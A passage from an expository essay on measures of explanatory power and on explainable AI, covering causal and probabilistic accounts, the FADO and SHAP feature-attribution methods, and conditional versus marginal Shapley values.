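as before. Nothing in the model influences the pressure, so setting it to low and learning that it is low have the same effect on the probability of a storm. Since the amended measure removes the needle by itself, Eva and Stern also use it as a criterion of relevance: c causally explains e if and only if its power over e is positive.

People usually ask for an explanation of a storm after it has happened, when its probability for them is 1 and nothing can raise it. Eva and Stern therefore use the probabilities that the causal model supplies, regardless of what anyone has observed since.

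Other background knowledge does affect the result, and they take it into account by intervening to set each known fact, because conditioning on those facts would give wrong answers. For example, if we condition on the needle having fallen, the probability of a storm is already 0.58 before we mention the pressure, and the power of low pressure drops from 0.85 to 0.48, although the needle has no effect on storms. If we set the needle by intervention, the power stays at 0.85.

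In the thrombosis example, knowing whether the woman was pregnant should affect the pill's explanatory power over a clot, and it does. The pill has no explanatory power in the population as a whole, but its power is about 0.26 if we know that the woman was not pregnant and half of all women take the pill.

The amended measure and Sprenger's still respond differently to how common a cause is. The second row of the table describes the same storm model in a region where the pressure is low on 90 per cent of days.

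| | Schupbach and Sprenger | Eva and Stern | Sprenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low pressure, for the storm | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.7 |
| The same, where low pressure is common | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.7 |
| Needle's fall, for the storm | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| Storm, for the low pressure | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |

Where low pressure is common, storms are common too, so citing the pressure removes little surprise. Eva and Stern consider this dependence on how common the cause is an advantage, since people tend to prefer abnormal causes as explanations. Sprenger thinks causal strength must not depend on this, because a drug's measured strength would then vary with whether a trial put 100 patients in the treatment group and 50 in the control group, or the other way round. Both positions are reasonable, because what was normal beforehand should affect a measure of surprise but not a measure of a drug's effect.

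### What the probabilistic measures get wrong

Roche and Sober (2022), in *Purely Probabilistic Measures of Explanatory Power*, doubt that any measure of this general kind can work. They describe four problems for measures that satisfy a seemingly weak condition, though the fourth affects only some of them. The condition is that hypothesis h1 has more power than h2 to explain a proposition e if e is more probable given h1 than given h2, and less probable given not-h1 than given not-h2.

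**Nonexplanations.** An effect of an event can score higher than a cause of it, even though the effect doesn't explain the event. The storm has an explanatory power of 0.78 over the low pressure that produced it, and a weak cause of the low pressure could easily score less. Schupbach and Sprenger rule out this comparison by applying their measure only to potential explanations, but Roche and Sober regard the restriction as a stipulation that hides the measure's failure. They think a measure should itself give nonexplanations less power than explanations.

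**Temporal shallowness.** A window breaks because a baseball hits it at 65 miles per hour. Roche and Sober think that we explain the breakage more powerfully if we add that someone threw the ball. But given the impact, the throw doesn't change the probability of the breakage, so adding it can't raise the explanation's score on the probabilistic measures. Similarly, biologists explain why sunflowers turn towards the sun by describing both the mechanism in the cells and the natural selection that spread it, but adding the selection doesn't raise the score.

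**Negative interactions.** Suppose that smoking and asbestos each cause lung cancer but partly inhibit each other. The probability of cancer is 0.05 with neither, 0.4 with either alone and 0.2 with both. One person in ten smokes, one in ten is exposed to asbestos, and the two exposures are independent. Jones smoked, inhaled asbestos and has cancer. By Schupbach and Sprenger's formula, "Jones smoked" has an explanatory power of 0.65, while "Jones smoked and inhaled asbestos" has only 0.32. The explanation that omits one of the two causes therefore scores higher.

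Schupbach and Sprenger require that adding an independent claim to the explanans leave its explanatory power unchanged. On their measure, "the pressure was low and a coin landed heads" therefore explains the storm exactly as well as "the pressure was low". Roche and Sober hold only that irrelevant additions *sometimes* reduce explanatory power, which is a milder view than Salmon's, but the measure doesn't meet even this condition. The simple difference P(e|h) − P(e|not h) does meet it, since adding the coin reduces the difference from 0.7 to 0.62.

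Eva and Stern's amendment solves the problem of nonexplanations, because bringing about an effect does not affect its cause. It does not solve the other three problems. The impact of the ball still screens off the throw, the two carcinogens still inhibit each other, and setting the coin to heads still carries no penalty.

A defender can say that temporal shallowness concerns explanatory depth rather than explanatory power. In Eva and Stern's example, a girl named Ettie asks her father why their football team lost. He answers that it was fifty points behind when the last quarter began, but she is satisfied only when he adds that the best player was injured in the opening minutes. Eva and Stern argue that the deficit has more explanatory power, though the injury may give a deeper explanation, and that Ettie has also moved on to a new question, why the team was so far behind. This reply is plausible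 for the football and baseballs examples but less convincing for the coin, because a criterion of relevance should exclude irrelevant facts.

### Trading predictive power against causal history

Kinney, in *Causal History, Statistical Relevance, and Explanatory Power*, builds depth into the measure. Kinney requires that an explanation gain power as an intervention on the cause makes the effect more probable. For causes that raise the probability of the effect, it must also gain power as the cause lies further back. With three formal conditions, including that power is zero when the intervention makes no difference, these requirements yield a family of measures:

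power = [P(e|do(c)) − P(e)] / [P(e|do(c)) + P(e) + α × proximity]

Proximity is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how few arrows separate the cause from the effect, relative to the longest distance in the graph. The weight α is positive, and the theorem does not fix its value.

In the football example, the injury leads to the deficit, which leads to the loss. Kinney supposes that the team loses with probability 0.3 in general, 0.8 given the injury and 0.99 given the deficit. The injury has proximity 0 and the deficit 0.5, so

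Injury: (0.8 − 0.3) / (0.8 + 0.3) ≈ 0.45

Deficit: (0.99 − 0.3) / (0.99 + 0.3 + 0.5α)

The injury is the more powerful explanation if α is greater than about 0.456. Kinney also proves that if an explanation raises the probability of the outcome, adding earlier generations of causes to it always increases its power, so including the baseball thrower would now strengthen the explanation.

The difficulty is that proximity depends on how many steps the modeller includes. When α is 0.5, the injury has slightly more explanatory power than the deficit. If the modeller adds one more variable between the deficit and the loss, such as the score with five minutes left, the deficit's proximity falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Its explanatory power then rises from just under 0.45 to 0.47, which is more than the injury's, though nothing about the match has changed. Kinney claims only that the measure describes cases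 in which depth and predictive power are what matters, not that it matches intuition everywhere.

### Specificity, proportionality and stability

Interventionists usually grade causal explanations by other properties. Lüchinger (2022), in *Searching Probabilistic Difference-Making within Specificity*, discusses the usual three:

- **Specificity** is the amount of control that the cause gives over the effect. A switch that turns a lamp on when it is up and off when it is down is maximally specific. If the lamp is on half the time whatever the position of the switch, the switch gives no control.
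- **Proportionality** is the degree to which an explanation includes the detail that matters to the effect and leaves out the rest.
- **Stability**, as before, is how well the relationship holds when background conditions change.

None of these explicitly mentions how much the cause changes the probability of the effect. Lüchinger asks whether specificity already covers it, and measures specificity by the uncertainty about the effect that setting the cause removes:

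specificity = H(E) − H(E|do(C))

H(E) is the entropy of the effect, which we get by multiplying the probability of each value by its base-2 logarithm, adding the results and reversing the sign. H(E|do(C)) is the average entropy of the effect after we set the cause, with each value of the cause weighted by how often it normally occurs. In the storm model, the entropy of the storm variable is 0.80 bits. Setting the pressure reduces it to an average of 0.52 bits, so the pressure has a specificity of 0.28 bits. Setting the needle doesn't reduce it, so the needle has a specificity of zero.

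For probabilistic difference-making, Lüchinger applies Schupbach and Sprenger's formula to every pairing of a value of the cause with a value of the effect, squares the results so that positive and negative ones don't cancel, and averages them. Lüchinger then calculated both quantities for 729 probability distributions over a two-valued cause and effect. They tend to rise and fall together, but there are many exceptions. Three of the distributions show one:

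| P(c) | P(e given c) | P(e given not c) | Specificity | Difference-making |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.56 |

From the second row to the third, specificity falls while difference-making rises. Lüchinger found similar exceptions among distributions with the same P(e) and among those with the same P(c). Specificity therefore does not contain probabilistic difference-making, so interventionists may have left something out of their list, unless proportionality or stability supplies it.

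The calculation shows that these two formulas can disagree, but how much we can conclude from this depends on whether the squared average is the right way to extend a measure designed for single hypotheses. By Sprenger's measure, the causes in the first and third rows are equally strong but act in opposite directions. Both of Lüchinger's quantities still differ between these rows because the cause is less evenly distributed in the third, so neither quantity measures only how much the cause matters.

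### Scarlet, red, or red or tickled

Proportionality is supposed to settle how much detail an explanation should include. In an example by the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a pigeon has learned to peck only at red targets, whatever their shade. It sees a scarlet target and pecks. "The target was red" seems a better explanation than "the target was scarlet", because the exact shade made no difference. Schupbach and Sprenger's measure doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. If the pigeon always pecks at red, either one guarantees the pecking, so both have a power of 1.

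Woodward's version of proportionality requires an explanation to convey accurately when the effect would have been different, without distinguishing between states of the cause that lead to the same effect. "Scarlet rather than not scarlet" fails because it wrongly implies that the pigeon would have ignored a crimson target. But Franklin-Hall points out that "scarlet rather than cyan" meets the requirement as well as "red rather than not red" does. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and ignores cyan, so everything this explanation implies is true, and each colour leads to a different response.

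The obvious repair is to require that the explanation cover every way in which the effect could have come about or failed to. This favours red over scarlet, but it would also turn explanations into long, nearly empty lists, because almost any event could have come about in many ways. Suppose the pigeon would also have pecked if someone had offered it food, tickled its chin or electrically stimulated its cerebellum. The best explanation would then be that the target was red, or the pigeon was offered food, or its chin was tickled, or its cerebellum was stimulated. Franklin-Hall argues that balancing the requirement against stability doesn't help.

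Sprenger's measure of strength errs in the same direction. Suppose the target is equally likely to be any of ten colours, three of them shades of red, and that something else makes the pigeon peck one time in ten, whatever the colour. If we average over the alternatives, scarlet has a strength of 0.7, red 0.9 and the whole list 1.

In *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, Blanchard (2020) defends interventionism, on which the purpose of an explanation is to identify interventions that would have changed the outcome. "Red rather than not red" contains all the information in "scarlet rather than cyan" and adds what would have happened with all the other colours. The long list lacks some of the information in "red". It implies that the pigeon would not have pecked if every item on the list had been absent, but not that changing the colour alone would have prevented the pecking.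 Blanchard therefore counts extra coverage as a merit only when it concerns alternatives to the circumstances already cited, as other colours are alternatives to scarlet. Tickling is not an alternative to a red target, since both can happen at once.

This removes the reason to prefer the list but gives no reason to prefer "red". Blanchard's second step supplies one. The list leaves open that the pigeon pecked because of a tickle, which suggests that preventing a tickle might have prevented the pecking. But nobody tickled the pigeon, so preventing a tickle would have changed nothing. Other things being equal, we should prefer an explanation that does not suggest useless interventions. Blanchard calls this principle "specificity", though it has little to do with the control that a switch gives over a lamp.

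The first step is convincing, and it answers the charge that interventionists must prefer the list. The second is more open to challenge, because the list doesn't assert that anyone tickled the pigeon. A critic could say that the list is only less informative, and that Blanchard has treated a fact about what listeners might infer as a fact about explanation. Still, the principle doesn't need Strevens's requirement that the ways of making a premise true be physically similar. It applies only to explanations of single events. If someone asks why pigeons peck in general, Blanchard thinks the list is a perfectly good answer.

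### How people rate explanations

Most of these arguments rely on judgments about which explanation seems better, so it matters whether other people share those judgments. Schupbach and Sprenger present their measure as an account of how people *ought* to judge explanatory power, and treat whether they do as a separate, empirical question. Schupbach ran the first experiment to test this. Participants saw balls drawn from one of two urns with known mixtures of black and white balls, and rated how well each urn would explain the draws. He compared several probabilistic measures with the ratings and concluded that his and Sprenger's measure fit the ratings best.

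The urn experiments cannot show whether people care about statistical relevance or about the effects of interventions. Because chance decides which urn the balls come from, nothing confounds the relationship between the urn and the draws. Learning that the experimenter used a certain urn therefore changes the probability of the draws exactly as much as choosing that urn would, so Eva and Stern's measure predicts the same ratings as the statistical measure. An experiment that separates the two would need a case like the barometer.

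Matteo Colombo, Leandra Bucher and Sprenger later ran five experiments on what influences such ratings. They varied how credible the hypothesis was initially, whether it was worded causally, how widely the explanation applied and how statistically relevant the hypothesis was to the evidence. Credibility strongly influenced the ratings on its own and also affected which other factors mattered. When the hypothesis was highly credible, statistical relevance affected the ratings but causal wording did not.

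The influence of credibility on the ratings conflicts with the reasoning behind Schupbach and Sprenger's measure, since they hold that a hypothesis's power to reduce surprise doesn't depend on how likely it was initially. They could reply that participants confused how well a hypothesis would explain the evidence with whether it was true. Ratings alone can't refute that reply, because a norm can be correct even if many people violate it. But Schupbach and Sprenger defend their conditions by appealing to intuition, and that defense would weaken if most people's intuitions turned out to differ. The small effect of causal wording is also weak evidence against the interventionists, because participants who read that a relationship is causal don't learn from this what would happen if someone intervened.

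## Explaining a model's output and explaining the world

The participants in those experiments knew what they were supposed to explain, but people who ask about AI decisions often don't specify this. Suppose a bank uses a program that predicts from an application form how likely the applicant is to default, and turns down anyone whose predicted risk is too high. "Why was this loan refused?" can mean "Which entries on the form led the program to predict a high risk?" It can also mean "What about this applicant's life makes repayment unlikely?" We can answer the first question by running the program on different forms. Running the program won't answer the second, which is about jobs, wages and debts.

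Explainable AI, or XAI, is the field that develops tools for explaining such programs. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, distinguish a narrow sense of the term, in which XAI explains the model, from a broad sense that also includes attempts to learn about the world from a model that predicts it well.

The same feature can lower a model's estimate of a risk and raise the risk itself. Researchers trained a model on hospital records of pneumonia patients, and it predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. This was true in the records because doctors had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. Asthma therefore explains why the model gave a patient a low risk, but among patients who receive the same care, asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed intensive care would have withheld it from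 patients with asthma, whose death rate was low because they had received it.

### Five small causal structures

*FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) uses five small causal models to illustrate the difference between predicting an outcome and changing it. The variables are abstract in the paper, but in the table, the outcome is whether a borrower defaulted, and the features come from invented records of past loans.

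| Structure | Example of the feature | Does it help to predict default? | Would changing it change default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | A higher interest rate | Yes | Yes |
| Confounded feature | Shopping at discount stores, when low income leads to both this and default | Only if the model doesn't see income | No |
| Mediator: the earlier cause | Losing a job, which leads to default by lowering income | Only if the model doesn't see income | Yes |
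| Mediator: the step between | Low income | Yes | Yes |
| Effect of the target | A call from a debt collector | Yes | No |
| Collider | A low credit score, when default and frequent credit applications both lower it | Yes | No |

The second and third rows show why prediction is a poor guide to intervention. Income screens off both discount shopping and job loss from default, but saving people's jobs would prevent defaults, while changing where they shop would not. Flaxman and colleagues measured this with SHAP, a widely used feature attribution method, on 50 random versions of each structure. SHAP gave the confounded feature a score of 0.07, though its true effect was 0, and gave the earlier cause 0.08, though its true effect was 1.08.

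SHAP made the opposite mistake with the last two rows. It scored the variable caused by the target at 0.52 and the collider at 0.53, about the same as the direct cause, although changing either would not have changed the outcome. A collider can also make an unrelated feature predictive. Having made few credit applications raises the probability of default given a low credit score, just as a good battery raises the probability of an empty fuel tank when a car won't start.

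### Estimating interventions from a table

FADO, the method that Flaxman and colleagues propose, tries to estimate the effects of interventions using only a table of observations. It first rescales every feature to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then estimates a feature's effect as the difference in the average outcome between setting the feature to 1 and setting it to −1, divided by the standard deviation of the outcome.

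Nobody knows these effects for most real data, so Flaxman and colleagues trained a neural network on invented data. They generated random causal models, drew a table of 512 rows from each, and calculated the true effects from the model's equations. The network receives only the table and learns to predict the effects. Training used about 1.2 million such tables from eleven families of causal model, some of which include hidden common causes. The trained network can estimate the effects of all the features in a new table at once.

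Probabilities alone don't determine which way the causal arrows point, but the shape of the random variation sometimes reveals the direction. Suppose Y is a multiple of X plus independent random noise. If the noise doesn't follow a bell curve, an equation that runs the wrong way, from Y to X, leaves errors that depend on Y. If everything follows a bell curve, both directions fit equally well.

When a table fits several causal models, FADO can at best average their effects, weighting each model by how plausible the training data make it. The meteorologist, for example, can't tell whether the pressure moves barometers or barometers control the weather. Pushing the needle down rather than holding it up changes the chance of a storm by 0 if the pressure moves barometers, and by 0.46 if barometers control the weather. If both cases were equally common in training, the ideal estimate would be 0.23,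 which is wrong in both, and further observation wouldn't improve it.

The next table gives the correlation between estimated and true effects in 500 new causal models with five features each. LiNGAM is an older algorithm that assumes straight-line relationships, noise that isn't bell-shaped, and no hidden confounders.

| | Straight lines, other noise | Straight lines, bell-curve noise | Hidden confounder |
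|---|---|---|---|
| FADO | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| LiNGAM | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| SHAP | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Simple correlation with the outcome | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

In a separate test with more varied noise, a hidden confounder reduced FADO's correlation from 0.95 to 0.74. On data with hidden confounders, a rival method that is given the true causal model reached 0.94, compared with 0.80 for FADO. Much of FADO's shortfall therefore seems to come from a lack of causal knowledge, which a larger dataset of the same kind would not provide.

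FADO did worse on a real marketing experiment. A retailer had randomly chosen which customers would receive an e-mail, and recorded who then visited its website. Flaxman and colleagues added some decoy columns, including a noisy copy of the outcome. The copy is an effect of the outcome, a structure FADO had handled perfectly in simulation. Here, though, FADO estimated the copy's effect as 1.03, when the truth was 0, and the e-mail's effect as −0.01, when the experiment showed 0.22. It did much better on 124 other randomised trials without decoys, where its estimates for the treatment had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects. Flaxman and colleagues conclude that FADO ranks features reliably but doesn't measure the size of their effects accurately, although in the e-mail data it also got the ranking wrong.

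### A rule that covers other inputs

Explaining a program is easier in one respect than explaining the world, because anyone with access to the program can run it on two forms that differ in a single entry, without hidden confounders. Nobody can observe the same applicant both with and without a job. Woodward's theory therefore seems well suited to explaining programs. Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, mentions several attempts to apply it to machine learning, including an earlier one of his own.

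On Buijsman's earlier account, an explanation of why a program b gave a certain output for an input x₁ is a rule G that meets two conditions:

1. G gives the same output as b for x₁, within a chosen margin of error.
2. There is at least one other input x₂ for which b gives a different output, and G gets that output right too.

"The program refuses applicants who earn less than 900 a month and approves the rest" meets both conditions if it is accurate. "You would have been approved with an income of 950" does not, because it leaves open what happens at 910. Such a statement can still help with recourse by giving the applicant a target. A list of the most important entries doesn't qualify either, because it doesn't show *how* the output depends on them. By this standard most feature attributions aren't explanations, though Buijsman thinks they are useful for discovering that a model relies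 on the wrong things.

In this account, the causes of a program's output are its inputs, regardless of what causes what outside the program. If a program calculates a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, the shadow's length explains the output, even though the flagpole's height explains the shadow's length.

An explanation has to be right about only one alternative input to qualify, so Buijsman also grades explanations by depth. For example, an image classifier labelled a picture of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana, but gave the right answer when the shovel was red or blue. "The picture was mostly yellow" would be a deeper explanation than a list of yellow pixels if the classifier also mistakes other mostly yellow pictures for bananas. As with the pigeon and the choice between red and scarlet, the question is how abstract an explanation should be.

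### Is explainable AI causal inquiry?

Karimi (2026), in *Position*, argues that explainable AI is "causality in disguise". He thinks the field has produced so many conflicting methods because it has ignored the standard by which to judge them, namely the true causal model of whatever system one is explaining. He sorts the field's work into six questions:

1. What explains the distribution of the data?
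2. What underlying factors generate the data?
3. How does the model turn inputs into outputs?
4. How do its internal mechanisms work?
5. Why did it make this particular decision?
6. Why would the decision have differed for another input?

Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that exactly matches the true causal model's prediction. His sufficiency theorem is that anyone who has the true causal model can answer all six questions, given some standard assumptions such as the absence of unmeasured confounders. His necessity theorem is that using any model that differs from the true one, either in an equation or in the probabilities of outside influences, leads to a wrong answer to at least one question.

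The first theorem holds because a complete causal model determines the result of every observation, intervention and counterfactual. The second relies on Karimi's stated assumption that any two different causal models in the class under consideration imply different answers to at least one of the six questions. The true model's answers are correct by definition, so any other model in the class implies a wrong answer to at least one question.

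The theorem therefore gives no independent reason to think that explanations must be causal. A follower of Salmon's 1971 theory would define a correct answer as one that gives the right cells with the right probabilities. A model in which barometers control the weather could meet that definition.

Karimi anticipates the charge and replies that his result "is not a tautology" because it defines an ideal for the field to approach. He compares the true causal model to the Bayes optimal classifier, which has the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve. But we can define an error rate without mentioning that classifier and then prove that no other does better, whereas Karimi's definition of a correct answer refers to the true causal model.

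The assumption can also fail. Suppose a fair coin U, which lands 0 or 1, determines a variable V, with V = U in one model and V = 1 − U in another. Both models have the same implications for what would happen to V and to anything V affects. Karimi must exclude such pairs from the class of models he considers.

Another problem is that the theorems refer to a single causal model, while the six questions concern both the world and the program. To find out how a program turns inputs into outputs, we need only the program. The storm-warning program returns 0.58 when the needle has fallen, whichever of the meteorologist's two worlds supplied its data. Karimi warns in his proof that a hidden common cause might confound the inputs and outputs. That could mislead someone who only observes a system, but a person who runs the program chooses the inputs. Karimi could treat the program as its own causal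 model, and elsewhere he does distinguish the model's causal structure from the world's. But then, for the third question, the necessity theorem would require only a copy of the program.

Karimi's practical advice is more persuasive than the theorems. He concedes that explanations based on correlation may be enough to detect patterns, biases or anomalies, but recommends causal models, even approximate ones, when people intend to act on an explanation. He also admits that this replaces one hard problem with another, discovering the causal model. FADO's results with hidden confounders show how hard that can be.

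### Dependence without causation

If a program can be its own causal model, its inputs should cause its outputs. Buijsman now denies that they do. He argues that a trained model is a mathematical function, and functions have no causes or effects. The square of 3 is 9, but 3 doesn't cause 9. Running the program on a computer is a causal process. But the same program can run on many computers, and if a faulty chip produces the wrong output, we blame the chip rather than conclude that the function has changed.

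Buijsman finds that Woodward's four conditions on an intervention still make sense if we replace "causes" with "determines". We can set an input without regard to where it usually comes from, and the change can reach the output only through the function. But we can also reason from output to input, because some tools calculate the smallest change to a form that would turn a refusal into an approval. We therefore still need a reason to say that the input explains the output and not the reverse.

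Buijsman answers that a program has an order of execution. It reads the income before it calculates the decision, and overwriting the decision afterwards doesn't change the income. This gives the right direction of explanation but, as Buijsman accepts, it relies on the causal order of events in the computers that run the program. A defender of the causal view could reply that the direction still comes from causation.

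The dispute is part of a wider one about whether all explanation is causal. Marc Lange discusses a mother who fails to divide 23 strawberries equally among her three children because 23 isn't divisible by 3. Trying harder wouldn't have helped. Lange calls this an explanation by constraint. Alexander Reutlinger, Lina Jansson and Juha Saatsi instead extend Woodward's approach to non-causal cases, so that any kind of counterfactual dependence matters. For instance, the mother could have succeeded with 24 strawberries. Lange objects that such dependence again holds in both directions, because we can also work out the original 23 from seven strawberries each and two left over.

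Constraints also explain some facts about AI. Suppose a program estimates each person's risk of carrying a disease, and 20 per cent of women but only 10 per cent of men are carriers. We might want three things from it: average estimates that match the true rate for each sex, the same average estimate for male and female carriers, and the same average estimate for male and female non-carriers. Call the average estimate a for carriers and b for non-carriers. If p is the proportion of carriers, the first requirement is

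p × a + (1 − p) × b = p

For women this gives b = 0.25 × (1 − a), and for men b ≈ 0.11 × (1 − a). Both equations hold only if a is 1 and b is 0, which means the program never makes a mistake. Buijsman cites a more general theorem of this kind and points out that it explains why developers who satisfy one standard of fairness keep violating another. An interventionist can add that the conflict would disappear if men and women carried the disease equally often, but no change to an imperfect program would remove it.

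This dispute matters less when we explain why a program refused a single loan. Whether or not we call the dependence causal, we find out which entries on the form mattered by asking what the program would have returned if they had been different.

### Do theories of scientific explanation apply to neural networks?

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez thinks most of them don't. He mainly criticizes a 2021 paper in which Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher apply four older theories of explanation to neural networks. For example, they deduce an image classifier's output from the image and the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and count this deduction as a deductive-nomological explanation.

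Páez objects that the weights aren't laws. They are particular facts about one artefact, and Hempel held that a list of particular facts isn't a law, however long it is. Páez adds that nobody could check whether such an explanation was true, because many different sets of weights fit the training data equally well. This second objection is weak, because anyone who has the trained network can read its weights from a file, even if the data don't determine them. A better objection is that the deduction includes every weight, even any that made no difference to the output for this image. Hempel's model had this problem with irrelevant premises long before anyone applied it to AI.

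The other theories have similar problems. Hempel's statistical model lets us expect the answer "cat" because the classifier nearly always recognises cats, but this shows only that the classifier is reliable. Salmon's theory requires causal processes that transmit marks or conserved quantities, but the layers of a network pass on numbers. Electricity does flow through the chips, but the same program may use different circuits when it runs again.

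Páez grants that counterfactual theories such as Lewis's and Woodward's suit AI better, since they don't require laws or physical processes. He would still speak of understanding instead of explanation, and he measures understanding by what people can do with a system. A simplified description that is false in its details may then be good enough. But one of the abilities he counts as understanding is telling what would have happened if things had been different. A description can't support that ability unless it identifies the features the output depends on, so changing the word doesn't remove the problem of relevance.

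*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2026 position paper by Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, including Karimi, also argues for lowering the field's ambitions. It recommends studying how models work without claiming to explain anything in the world, and having experts check a model's outputs directly.

### More than one kind of explanation

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, treat both the model and the patterns in its data as legitimate objects of explanation. They hold that different purposes call for different kinds of explanation, and see no need to choose a single theory. Tracing what the parts of a network do resembles mechanistic explanation. The information bottleneck theory, which describes how a network discards information about its inputs while keeping what helps predict the output, is closer to Salmon's statistical relevance.

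Pluralism fits the way people use these tools. Boge and Mosig describe physicists who trained a network to distinguish real signals from background noise in particle data. When the physicists removed information about certain physical quantities from the data, the network's performance collapsed. This showed what information the network used, but not how it used it. That may be enough for a physicist who wants to know which quantities identify a signal, but an engineer who wants to repair the network will need to know more.

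But accepting several kinds of question doesn't mean accepting every answer to them. The debt collector's call may explain why the program predicted a default, but it doesn't explain why the borrower defaulted, whatever the questioner's purpose. Boge and Mosig therefore require that any explanation of the world drawn from a model be testable, like other scientific explanations. In the marketing data, the noisy copy of the outcome predicted visits almost perfectly, but finding the effect of sending an e-mail required assigning e-mails at random.

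## Crediting input features: correlation or use

We can test a program by running it on different inputs. We usually report the results as feature attributions, which are numbers for how much each input feature contributed to one output. The best-known attributions, including those that SHAP produces, are Shapley values. Some versions of Shapley values credit a feature only if the program uses it, while others also credit a feature that merely correlates with something the program uses.

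### Dividing a prediction among features

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way for players who cooperate in a game to divide their earnings. Imagine that the players join one at a time, and that each receives the amount by which joining increases the group's earnings. This amount depends on who has joined already, so we average it over every possible order. If v(S) is what a group S can earn and there are M players, player j receives

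φⱼ = the sum, over every group S without j, of [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S with j) − v(S)]

where |S| is the number of players in S, and the first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S join before j. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, list four properties that only this division has. The payments add up to the total earnings, players who always contribute equally receive the same, a player who never adds anything receives nothing, and when two games are combined, each player's payments add up.

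To explain a prediction, we treat the features as players and divide among them the difference between this output and the program's average output. If a bank's program predicts a 30 per cent risk of default for one applicant and 10 per cent on average, the features' attributions add up to 20 percentage points.

We still need to define v(S), the program's output when we know only the features in S. Most programs can't run on a half-empty form, so someone has to decide how to fill in the rest:

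- **Conditional attribution** fills in the omitted features with values from cases that share the known ones, so that v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].
- **Marginal attribution** fills them in with values from all cases, so that v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

Here E stands for an average, and x_S for the applicant's own values of the features in S. Suppose we know that an applicant has a low income and have omitted the neighbourhood. Conditional attribution averages the model's output over the neighbourhoods of other people with that income, while marginal attribution averages it over everybody's. In their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out that the two agree only when the features are independent. They consider the choice between the two to be often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution.

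Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017 and defined it by conditional averages. Because these are hard to estimate, Lundberg and Lee approximated them with marginal averages. Aas and colleagues set out to improve the approximation. Others concluded that SHAP should be defined by marginal averages instead.

### Two features that are always equal

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, imagine a program f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores x₂. In the data, x₁ and x₂ are both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half. The output for the input (1, 1) is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the difference of 0.5 is the credit to divide between the two features.

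| Known features | Average output, conditional | Average output, marginal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only in the third row. If we learn that x₂ is 1 and fill in x₁ conditionally, x₁ must be 1, so the output is 1. If we fill in x₁ from all cases, x₁ is 1 only half the time.

With conditional averages, the feature added first raises the output from 0.5 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.25. With marginal averages, x₁ adds 0.5 in either order and x₂ adds nothing, so x₁ gets 0.5 and x₂ gets 0.

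The guarantee that a player who never adds anything receives nothing applies to v, not to the program. Under the conditional definition, x₂ adds something to v because it carries information about x₁, so it can receive credit. Conditional attribution in effect applies the probability criterion of relevance, and marginal attribution applies the intervention criterion. Salmon's screening-off rule would not exclude x₂ here, because x₁ and x₂ are always equal, so each screens off the other from the output.

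### The argument for marginal attribution

Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal version with an argument that we can set out in five steps:

1. To say how much a feature's value contributed to an output, we need to know what fixing the feature at that value does to the output.
2. Observing a value is not the same as fixing it, because an observed value also tells us about the features that correlate with it.
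3. What we want to explain is the program's output, and the causes of that output are the numbers someone feeds to the program. We should distinguish these from the person's real features, although the two normally match.
4. Changing one number on the form leaves the other numbers as they were, however strongly the real features affect one another.
5. So when we fix some inputs, the others should keep their usual joint distribution, which is what marginal attribution assumes.

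In symbols, E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], where Y is the program's output. This is why many people call marginal attribution "interventional". A clerk who types in a higher income does not change the applicant's job or neighbourhood, so we don't need to know how income and neighbourhood are related in the world.

Steps 2 and 4 are hard to dispute. The contentious steps are 3, which limits the question to the program, and 5, which may require running the program on people who could not exist.

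### Sex and lifting ability

Janzing and colleagues credit much of their argument to an earlier paper by Datta, Sen and Zick, *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*. The paper describes a removals company that uses a program to help it choose staff. The program's inputs include sex and lifting ability, which correlate with each other and with the program's decisions. It matters which of the two the program uses, because the company may be able to defend reliance on lifting ability as a business necessity.

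Datta and colleagues measure the influence of an input i on any quantity Q that interests us, such as the proportion of women the program approves:

influence of i = Q(actual inputs) − Q(inputs with i replaced by a random draw)

The random draw comes from the whole population, which breaks the correlation between i and the other inputs. In their example, randomising the entry for sex does not change the number of women approved, but randomising lifting ability increases it by 20 per cent, so the program is using lifting ability.

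They then trained programs on two real datasets, once with sex as an input and once without. One set of programs predicted income from US census data, and the other predicted arrests from a survey of young people. These are the results for logistic regression, a simple type of model:

| | Correlation between sex and output | Influence of sex |
|---|---|---|
| Income, sex included | 0.218 | 0.036 |
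| Income, sex left out | 0.215 | 0 |
| Arrests, sex included | 0.265 | 0.135 |
| Arrests, sex left out | 0.253 | 0 |

Removing sex barely changed the correlations, so they can't tell us whether a program received sex as an input.

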